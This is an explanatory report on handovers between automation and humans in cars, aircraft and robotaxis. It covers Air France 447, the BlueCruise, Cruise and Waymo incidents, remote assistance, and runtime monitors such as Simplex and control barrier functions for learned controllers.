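If a car allows only the mean takeover time, four in ten drivers will not have enough time to respond. Even if it allows 8 seconds, a fleet that makes 10,000 takeover requests a day will get 100 late responses. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with the mean, so anything that slows the typical driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more. The driver's first movement of the brake or wheel only starts the recovery, and it may be the wrong movement.

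### Bainbridge's "Ironies of automation"

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do badly at taking back control. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

People are poor at monitoring automation and at taking over from it. Research on vigilance suggested that they cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Their manual skills fade without practice, and they lose track of the state of the process because they are no longer controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators in industrial plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone may have two seconds to take in the situation.

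Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training its operators. Airlines can provide that training, but car makers mostly cannot train drivers.

Her argument shows that automation makes the remaining human task harder, not that it makes the whole system less safe. Flying became much safer as airliners became more automated. Whether the gains outweigh the harder task has to be measured for each system.

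### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows that a handover can fail even when the alert works and the crew respond immediately. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. According to the BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust control.

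The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules that converts a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. Normal law limits the angle of attack to prevent a stall, but the version of alternate law that took over did not. The co-pilots therefore had to fly by hand at high altitude without that protection, and neither had trained to fly by hand at that height.

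The pilot flying took the controls at once. He made large side-to-side corrections and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other pilot said "we've lost the speeds", but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which relies on pitch and thrust settings instead of measured speed. No message on their screens clearly indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed.

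From 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The BEA lists several possible reasons why the crew did not act on the warning. Two short warnings at the start could have seemed false. The shaking that comes with a stall can be mistaken for a sign of flying too fast. The steering guidance bars kept disappearing and reappearing, and may have suggested that the pilot's inputs were correct.

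The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, at an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and less than three minutes later it hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

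The false speed readings lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right. The automation handed full control to the crew at once. If it had instead held a safe pitch and thrust for that minute and displayed "airspeed unreliable", the crew would probably have had time to understand the problem.

The BEA criticised the emergency procedures for assuming that a crew would first keep control of the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the crew lost control of the flight path, which made diagnosis impossible. The BEA found that other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure. For the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on similar assumptions about pilots' responses.

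A learned controller that hands over control when its inputs look wrong would create the same problem, because the person would take over in the conditions that are hardest to interpret, possibly with the same bad sensor data.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

In the two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise in 2024, neither driver began to respond. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways but requires them to watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks where they are looking. If a driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car alerts them. If they do not look back, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually slows down or stops.

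On 24 February 2024, a Ford on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station, had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

The camera system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. Because a 0.2-second glance at the road reset its timer, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. At 74.7 mph, the car would cover 160 metres each time the driver looked away. According to the NTSB, the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. On the lit, straight road, he had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds.

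On 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old driver was driving her Ford at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stopped car. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08. She had received one alert, 26 seconds before impact. The camera system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road for the last five seconds.

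An image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. To test this explanation, investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look directly at a phone. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded his gaze as on the windscreen. The camera faced the driver, so it could not capture an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

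The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, whose distraction it linked to overreliance on the automation. For the Philadelphia crash, it also blamed the effects of alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened. The contributing factors it listed included the car's failure to detect the Honda in San Antonio, and the driver's speed and Ford's decision to allow it in Philadelphia. Ford did not expect the cars' sensors to trigger emergency braking in such conditions, so an attentive driver was the only reliable protection, and the camera system could not confirm that the driver was paying attention.

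### Recommendations and crash rates

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its vehicles warn drivers about short glances away from the road that add up over time, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also asked Ford to limit speeding and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers can currently switch that braking off. The requests apply only to new vehicles, and the NTSB asked Ford to reply within 90 days.

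The NTSB also wants NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already has stricter criteria for its top ratings. These require an alert after a driver looks away for three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 80% of the last five seconds before the crash, and at that rate he would have reached the ten-second limit in 12.5 seconds.

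Stricter monitoring makes partial automation more annoying to use, but this is probably not a serious drawback, because the best evidence suggests that partial automation does not prevent crashes. In a 2024 study cited by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After controlling for factors such as headlight quality, it found that the cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, but manufacturers should have to show that they do. For now, regulators can restrict these systems without much risk of losing a safety benefit.

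### The earlier Tesla investigations

The first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot measured the driver's attention by detecting slight turning force on the steering wheel. During the 37 minutes it was on, it detected that force for only 25 seconds. In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a driver was playing a game on his phone when Autopilot steered his Tesla out of its lane and into a highway barrier, killing him.

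After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to measure drivers' attention better and to prevent the use of partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. Ford did not make such systems then, but its later BlueCruise system included versions of both improvements. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode works only on approved highways. These safeguards are better than Autopilot's were, but the Philadelphia crash shows that a driver can look towards the windscreen without paying attention, and drivers can learn to satisfy whatever measure a system uses.

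Better instruction would probably not have prevented these crashes. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of its investigations of partial automation. Drivers who know they have to supervise the car can still stop doing so after it has driven thousands of miles without trouble.

### When a person wrongly overrides the automation

A person can also take control when the automation should have kept it. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, where the speed limit was 30 mph, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a partial automation system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator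 to 100%.

The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*) and that he had passed out (The Next Web, *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*). Tesla's head of AI wrote that the accelerator was still down after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither these statements nor the preliminary report establishes why the driver pressed the pedal, and the report gives no probable cause. He may have lost consciousness, mistaken the accelerator for the brake or pressed it deliberately.

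Whatever the reason turns out to be, the crash is evidence about the design rule that the accelerator overrides the automation. Cars generally follow this rule so that a driver can correct a system that slows down needlessly, but it gives a mistaken or unconscious driver the same authority as an alert one.

Reversing the rule would also be dangerous. The 737 MAX pilots and the captain of Qantas flight 72 were right to fight the automation, but the pilot of Air France 447 made the wrong inputs, and normal law would have restrained him. A reasonable compromise for cars is to treat inputs differently according to the harm they can do. The brake should always work immediately. Full acceleration towards a visible obstacle, or at more than twice the speed limit, could require a second, deliberate press. Some drivers will have a good reason to accelerate hard, such as getting off a railway crossing,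 so the car should briefly delay the command rather than block it.

Existing technology could support a milder version of this rule. Some speed assistance systems push back against the driver's foot above the speed limit, and others prevent the car from exceeding it. Such limits work equally well with learned and hand-written controllers, because they depend only on the pedal, the speed and the road.

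### Failures that produce no alert

On Air France 447, the computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed and alerted the crew. A learned controller may not give such a warning, because a network can assign high confidence to its output even for an input that its training did not cover. If the system does not detect the error, it will not alert the driver or pilot to take over.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla in 2024 after crashes in fog and other poor visibility. According to Condon, the software failed to alert drivers to take control. The agency moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

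Hand-written automation can also fail without giving a warning, as the autothrottle did on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, but its engineers can read the conditions that trigger a warning and check whether any are missing.

Adding a detector for such failures helps less than its accuracy suggests, because drivers may come to rely on it. Suppose a controller makes ten dangerous errors in every 100,000 kilometres. Without alerts, watchful drivers miss 5% of them, so 0.5 errors go uncorrected. A new detector gives a timely alert for nine of the ten, and drivers miss only 1% of those, or 0.09 errors. If drivers who now expect an alert miss 60% of the errors it doesn't flag, the total rises to 0.69, which is more than without the detector. The detector improves safety only if drivers miss fewer than 41% of the unflagged errors.

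These invented figures illustrate a real effect. The officers of the Royal Majesty relied on a position alarm in much the same way. Developers should therefore test a detector together with drivers who have had weeks to get used to it, and count the errors that nobody corrected.

### Which remedies help

Better monitoring is the easiest improvement. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, and Euro NCAP's criteria would have covered the repeated glances in San Antonio. However, Ford's system was not designed to detect alcohol. Congress gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue a rule on technology to prevent impaired driving, and the agency missed the deadline.

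Even a perfect eye tracker cannot measure whether a driver is ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people drive a very reliable system on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of them crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, and many apparently expected the car to avoid it. Monitoring drivers' gaze therefore reduces one cause of late takeovers, but it still leaves drivers supervising the automation, a role Bainbridge considered unsuitable for people.

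Earlier alerts work well for limits that a car can predict. A map can show that an approved highway ends in two kilometres, which at 74.7 mph gives the driver a minute to prepare. The car can also respond early to gradual changes such as thickening fog, if it measures visibility separately from the driving network. But it cannot warn of a stopped vehicle before detecting it, and in Philadelphia the radar detected the vehicle far too late for any driver to respond.

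A gradual transfer avoids the sudden loss of help that the Air France crew experienced. A car could keep steering while the driver's hands return to the wheel, and release control only after a second or two of steady input. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they could steer along with the automation, although the car held its lane less precisely. This benefit applies only when drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel, so hands-free systems don't provide it.

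Sharing control can also leave people unsure who has it. Near the end of the flight, both Air France pilots moved their sticks at once, and earlier each had taken control from the other without announcing it. A car that shares steering with its driver should therefore still show one of the two as responsible, and change the display only when the transfer is complete.

The most thorough remedy is to remove the duty to supervise. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at this level, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. That is longer than the 99th-percentile response time in the example above, and a car at 74.7 mph travels 334 metres in that time. More importantly, the car begins to stop by itself if the driver takes longer. It still has to detect that it needs help and drive safely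 until the driver takes over.

Removing the driver's duty to supervise is therefore a poor remedy for the systems that currently need supervision most. If a car does not respond to stationary vehicles at highway speed, telling the driver to stop watching would not make it safer. Until such a system can handle those situations or stop safely without help, its maker should limit its speed to what its sensors can support and monitor the driver strictly. At Level 4, no driver has to be ready to take over, so the car needs another way to deal with situations it cannot resolve.

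## Remote assistance and automatic stopping in driverless vehicles

A driverless vehicle that cannot resolve a situation can request help from a remote worker or stop on its own. Both failed in the incidents described below. In Austin, a robotaxi correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. In San Francisco, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved off to find a better place to stop while she was underneath it.

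### How a vehicle asks for help

Remote assistance means information or advice from a person who is not in the vehicle and does not drive it. A request usually has five steps:

1. Something triggers it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives the example of an unusual road closure. May Mobility's vehicles ask for approval before doing anything outside their pre-approved behaviour.
2. The vehicle sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or a proposed action for the person to approve.
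3. The remote worker looks at images from the vehicle, which arrive a fraction of a second late.
4. The worker replies.
5. The driving software checks the reply against its own view of the scene, then follows or rejects it.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the workers respond only to specific requests. They do not watch the vehicles continuously, so each worker has to understand an unfamiliar street from scratch.

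In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over the network. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Tesla told him that its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph, and 4 metres at 30 mph. Delay matters much less when remote staff only give advice, because the vehicle's own software can brake for a pedestrian without waiting for a reply.

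The companies rely heavily on this distinction, but it is less clear in practice. Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If a stopped car is waiting for advice, giving it can also have the same effect as pressing the accelerator. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the important question is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together, and the Austin incident supports him.

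### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The official account so far is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page that the agency may revise.

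An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its stop arms out. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the worker replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did a car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

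The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered no, what the images showed or how confident Waymo's software was that the signals were active. It has added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). The final report will take the agency's usual one to two years, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*, so it is unlikely before 2027. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a separate NHTSA investigation into whether an earlier Waymo recall fixed the problem of passing school buses.

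Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US driver's license, both of which Markey's office asked about, seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical one-way delay for its US centres is 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so slightly older images should have shown them too.

### Whether one answer should release the vehicle

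All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can do this fairly reliably when the danger is physical, such as a pedestrian directly ahead, but it is much harder when the advice is about what a signal means. The vehicle requests help because its software cannot interpret the situation with confidence, which also makes it bad at recognising a wrong answer.

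Suppose the software is 90% confident that a school bus has active signals, its confidence is well calibrated, and remote workers asked whether the signals are active answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 900, and workers wrongly answer "no" in 18 of those. The signals are inactive in the other 100, and workers correctly answer "no" in 98. Of the 116 "no" answers, 18, or about 16%, are wrong and would release the car past a bus with active signals. If the software had been only 50% confident, 2% of the "no" answers would be wrong.

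Asking a second worker would reduce the share of wrong releases from 16% to about 0.4% if the two made their errors independently. But both would probably see the same images, and if the second worker repeated half of the first worker's errors, about 9% of releases would still be wrong. A clearer view from another camera might help more than a second worker.

A single "no" from a remote assistant should not be enough to release a vehicle stopped for a school bus. There is a good argument for letting the answer decide, because the vehicle requested help with a question it could not settle, and if a person can never overrule its sensors, it may wait indefinitely for a bus that has broken down with its lights on. But a bus picking up children usually leaves within a minute or so, and the vehicle can detect the stop arms folding in. Waiting therefore usually means a short delay, whereas a wrong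 release could kill a child.

The wording of the question also made the reply hard to check, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. With two separate questions, the software could identify which part of its assessment the worker disputed. If the worker answered that the vehicle was not a school bus when the cameras clearly showed that it was, the software could send a closer image and keep the car stopped.

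Koopman warns in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that rare situations with their own rules are a likely weakness of end-to-end learning. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this weakness caused the Austin incidents. If he is right about the weakness, however, learned vehicles will most need human help in the situations where they are least able to check whether that help is correct.

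### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The fullest account is Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). It contains a law firm's report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Cruise paid for both. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a timeline.

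The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had already crossed the Cruise car's lane when a human-driven Nissan hit her in the next one.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
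| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

In the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. It calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian by starting to brake 0.78 seconds earlier, but that is the moment she landed in its lane, so the software would have had no time to react. The better opportunity came 2.1 seconds before that, when the Nissan hit her in view of the Cruise car's cameras. The software did not slow the car in response, and the car later sped up slightly. Koopman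 is right that a vehicle should brake when a pedestrian is hit in the next lane, because nobody can predict where the person will end up.

The second movement has a clearer explanation. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had made contact. It was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The software based its estimate on where it had last tracked the woman, but the car's body hid most of her, and the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over.

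A second error made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, and the software did not accept the position as a valid stopping place.

The car dragged the pedestrian because its software failed to determine where she was after the collision. A better object classifier would not have prevented this, since the software already treated every object it hit that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and one wheel was slipping as her body resisted the movement, but no part of the system combined these signs to infer that somebody was under the car. The car stopped only when the system interpreted the mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault.

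According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because of what the company had told regulators. Cruise has since closed.

### What a minimal risk condition depends on

Cruise designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not that designers show the risk is as low as possible.

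The safest way to stop depends on what has happened. Pulling over is safer than blocking a lane if a camera fails on a clear road, but any movement is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Stopping in the lane is also risky on a fast road, as the two BlueCruise crashes show.

Cruise's five "degraded states" helped only after the dragging had begun. They ranked faults by how well the car could still drive, from a minor problem that could wait until the end of the day to a complete loss of its main driving system. The wheel-speed mismatch put the car into one of these states, which ended the dragging. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the car was able to pull over. The degraded states could not prevent the pullover because they ranked only the car's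 own faults, and the software was instead wrong about whether pulling over was safe.

The remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving after less than two. Waiting for them would have done little harm on a city street with a 25 mph limit. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road as fast as possible.

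The response to a more recent collision went better. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old child who had run out from between stopped cars. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, reports that the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, so a person had a chance to assess the scene before the car moved. This was an easier case than the one in San Francisco, because the child had minor injuries and had walked to the side of the road.

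### Staffing, delay and training

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles send requests for help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. May Mobility replied that these rates are not comparable between companies and could mislead.

May Mobility has a point, because a low number of requests can also mean that vehicles fail to request help when they should. The Cruise car began its pullover without waiting for advice. But regulators could ask for the number of requests together with the response times and the share of wrong answers, which would be much harder to misread.

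An average workload can be misleading. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. On average, 50 of the 70 workers would be busy. A power cut that put out the traffic lights would be another common-cause failure, because it would affect many vehicles at once. If each vehicle then asked for help three times an hour, 9,000 requests would arrive in the first hour, but the staff could answer only 4,200, leaving 4,800 waiting.

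During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo said that a surge of requests from its vehicles about dark traffic lights had delayed some replies. School Bus Fleet also reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Staying stopped is therefore not always safe, and a company needs either spare staff to answer requests or vehicles that can handle dark traffic lights without asking for help.

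Companies told Markey that their typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office treats these differences as a serious danger but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay makes remote assistance unsafe. When the car is stationary, the delay probably matters less than the few seconds a person needs to understand the scene. It becomes important if the car is moving or the scene changes while the worker is answering.

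Half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They need a local driver's license but not a US one. Senator Markey is right that traffic rules, such as those for school buses, differ between countries, but a license alone does not show that somebody can recognise a stop arm in a small or blurred image. Waymo also tests its workers for colour blindness and spatial recognition.

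Aurora described its training in more detail. New staff take courses, shadow colleagues and practise under supervision before the company assesses them. They work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks away from the desk and limits on personal devices. These precautions are sensible, but 12 hours is a long shift when one careless answer can release a truck. These details also don't show how often workers are wrong, which companies could measure by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work, much as airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans.

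### When to stay stopped and when to move

The incidents suggest different defaults for different kinds of stop.

| Reason for stopping | Default | What should allow the vehicle to move |
|---|---|---|
| It may have hit a person or an unidentified object | Stay stopped | A person confirms where everybody is, including under the vehicle |
| A school bus or police officer requires it to stop | Stay stopped | The sensors detect the end of the signal, or a person explains why it does not apply and a second check agrees |
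| A fault, with no sign of a collision | Pull over if the path is visibly clear | Repair, or a person approves a short move |
| No reply from remote staff | Stay stopped if already stopped for safety; otherwise pull over | A reply, or a clear change in the scene |
| It is blocking an emergency vehicle | Request urgent help | A responder or remote worker directs it, after a check for people nearby |

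Aurora's trucks follow a version of the fourth rule. If nobody answers a request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

The first rule is hardest to apply on a fast road, where traffic may hit a stationary car before a remote worker has looked at the images. The vehicle could move sooner there if its sensors showed that the person was clear of it, but failing to detect anybody would not be enough. If the software was tracking a pedestrian beside the car and then lost her, it should treat her as still nearby until it finds her again. A learned tracker may not do this unless its developers require it, because its training data probably contains very few cases of people disappearing under cars.

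A human reply that makes the vehicle more cautious should take effect at once, because a mistake usually causes only a delay. To release the vehicle, the person replying should have to explain what the sensors detected, and the release should expire if the scene changes. When the disputed object is, for example, a plastic bag, the vehicle can also move off at walking pace and keep checking. It can't do that with a school bus, since passing one is illegal at any speed.

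Developers should also be careful about using these replies as training data. If the "No" from Austin went into a training set as a correct label, it would train the network to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as safe to pass, and later cars might pass one without requesting assistance.

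## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a controller during operation and can limit or replace its commands. It can react in a fraction of a second, whereas a remote worker needs several seconds to understand a scene, which is too slow to catch a dangerous steering or braking command. Monitors are attractive for learned controllers because engineers may be able to prove that a simple monitor and backup controller work, which nobody can yet do for a large driving network.

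### The Simplex design

The best-known version is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", according to Crenshaw (2008). A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine, while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule determines when the trusted controller takes over.

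*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but it is easy to check whether a list is in order. If the fast program's result fails the check or arrives late, a slow program that engineers have proved correct does the sorting.

Commands to a physical machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Under Sha's rule, the system therefore checks only whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions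 that the secondary one can handle.

The standards organisation ASTM calls this approach run-time assurance. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies mainly to drones. The standard adds a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses them. It also requires designers to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a backup can deal with it. If a drone's monitor works at any height but its backup needs 100 metres to recover, the system has no coverage below 100 metres.

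ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving the complex function safe in advance, though regulators decide whether to accept it. The approach lets developers update the function after certification with few other changes, which suits networks they retrain often. ASTM warns against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

### A switching rule for braking

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the trusted controller can simply brake. The monitor has to switch to it while there is still room to stop:

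switching distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

The stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. As long as the obstacle is further away than that, the monitor can allow any command from the network.

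| Case | Monitor switches at | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs | 43 m | 43 m | Stops just in time |
| Speed sensor reads 15 m/s | 26 m | 43 m | Hits the obstacle at 14 m/s (32 mph) |
| Wet road halves the braking | 43 m | 77 m | Hits the obstacle at 14 m/s (32 mph) |

The second case shows why a monitor needs independent inputs. If the network and the monitor both use a faulty speed sensor, the network will probably brake late, and the monitor will not correct it because its calculation contains the same error. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that defeated the position alarm on the Royal Majesty.

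A monitor with a second source of speed, such as radar, could use the higher reading and switch at 43 metres. However, if the second source wrongly read 25 metres per second, the monitor would switch at 65 metres and brake too early.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) proves a more general form of this lesson. It represents a car's software as a graph whose arrows show where errors can spread. A monitor that checks a learned obstacle detector must not use the output of any learned function that feeds the detector, because one error could then make both wrong. The monitor may use a function with no path to or from the detector, such as lane detection.

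Their definition of independence follows the flow of data through the software, so two functions can count as independent even if they read the same camera. Sun glare might then defeat both at once. Suppose it does, and that the lane error alone would cause a crash 10% of the time, the missed obstacle alone would cause one 90% of the time, and the lane error misleads the monitor half the time. By their formulas, the chance of a crash is 91% with no monitor, 10% with a monitor that ignores lane data and about 51% with one that uses them. Whether the added risk is marginal, as the paper says, depends on the probabilities. The paper correctly says that neither monitor's guarantee covers this double failure.

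### Reachability analysis

The 43-metre rule leaves slightly too little room to stop, because the car could accelerate between checks. Reachability analysis accounts for this by calculating every state the machine could reach in that time. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.5 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch at 46.5 metres.

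If the model includes everything the machine and its surroundings can do, the backup can recover from any state the network's commands can put the machine in. Proving this requires no knowledge of how the network works.

However, the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. An analysis that assumes dry-road braking is wrong on a wet road. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the weakest braking they expect, but the monitor would then switch at about 81 metres in all weather.

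The calculation can also take too long. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that it may need more memory and processing power than a real-time system has, and that it scales badly to machines with many variables. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points to versions that finish within the computing time available during operation.

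### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention than a sudden switch. It is a formula for the remaining safety margin, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may reduce the margin only slowly, and more slowly as the margin shrinks.

In the braking example, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. A designer might let the margin shrink each second by no more than its current size. A car travelling at 20 metres per second could then keep its speed until it was 63 metres from the obstacle, where the margin is 20 metres. If the car had not slowed by the time the margin was 10 metres, the rule would require braking at about 2.6 metres per second squared. This rule guarantees that the margin never falls below zero, provided the model is accurate and the machine can always brake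 or steer as hard as the rule requires.
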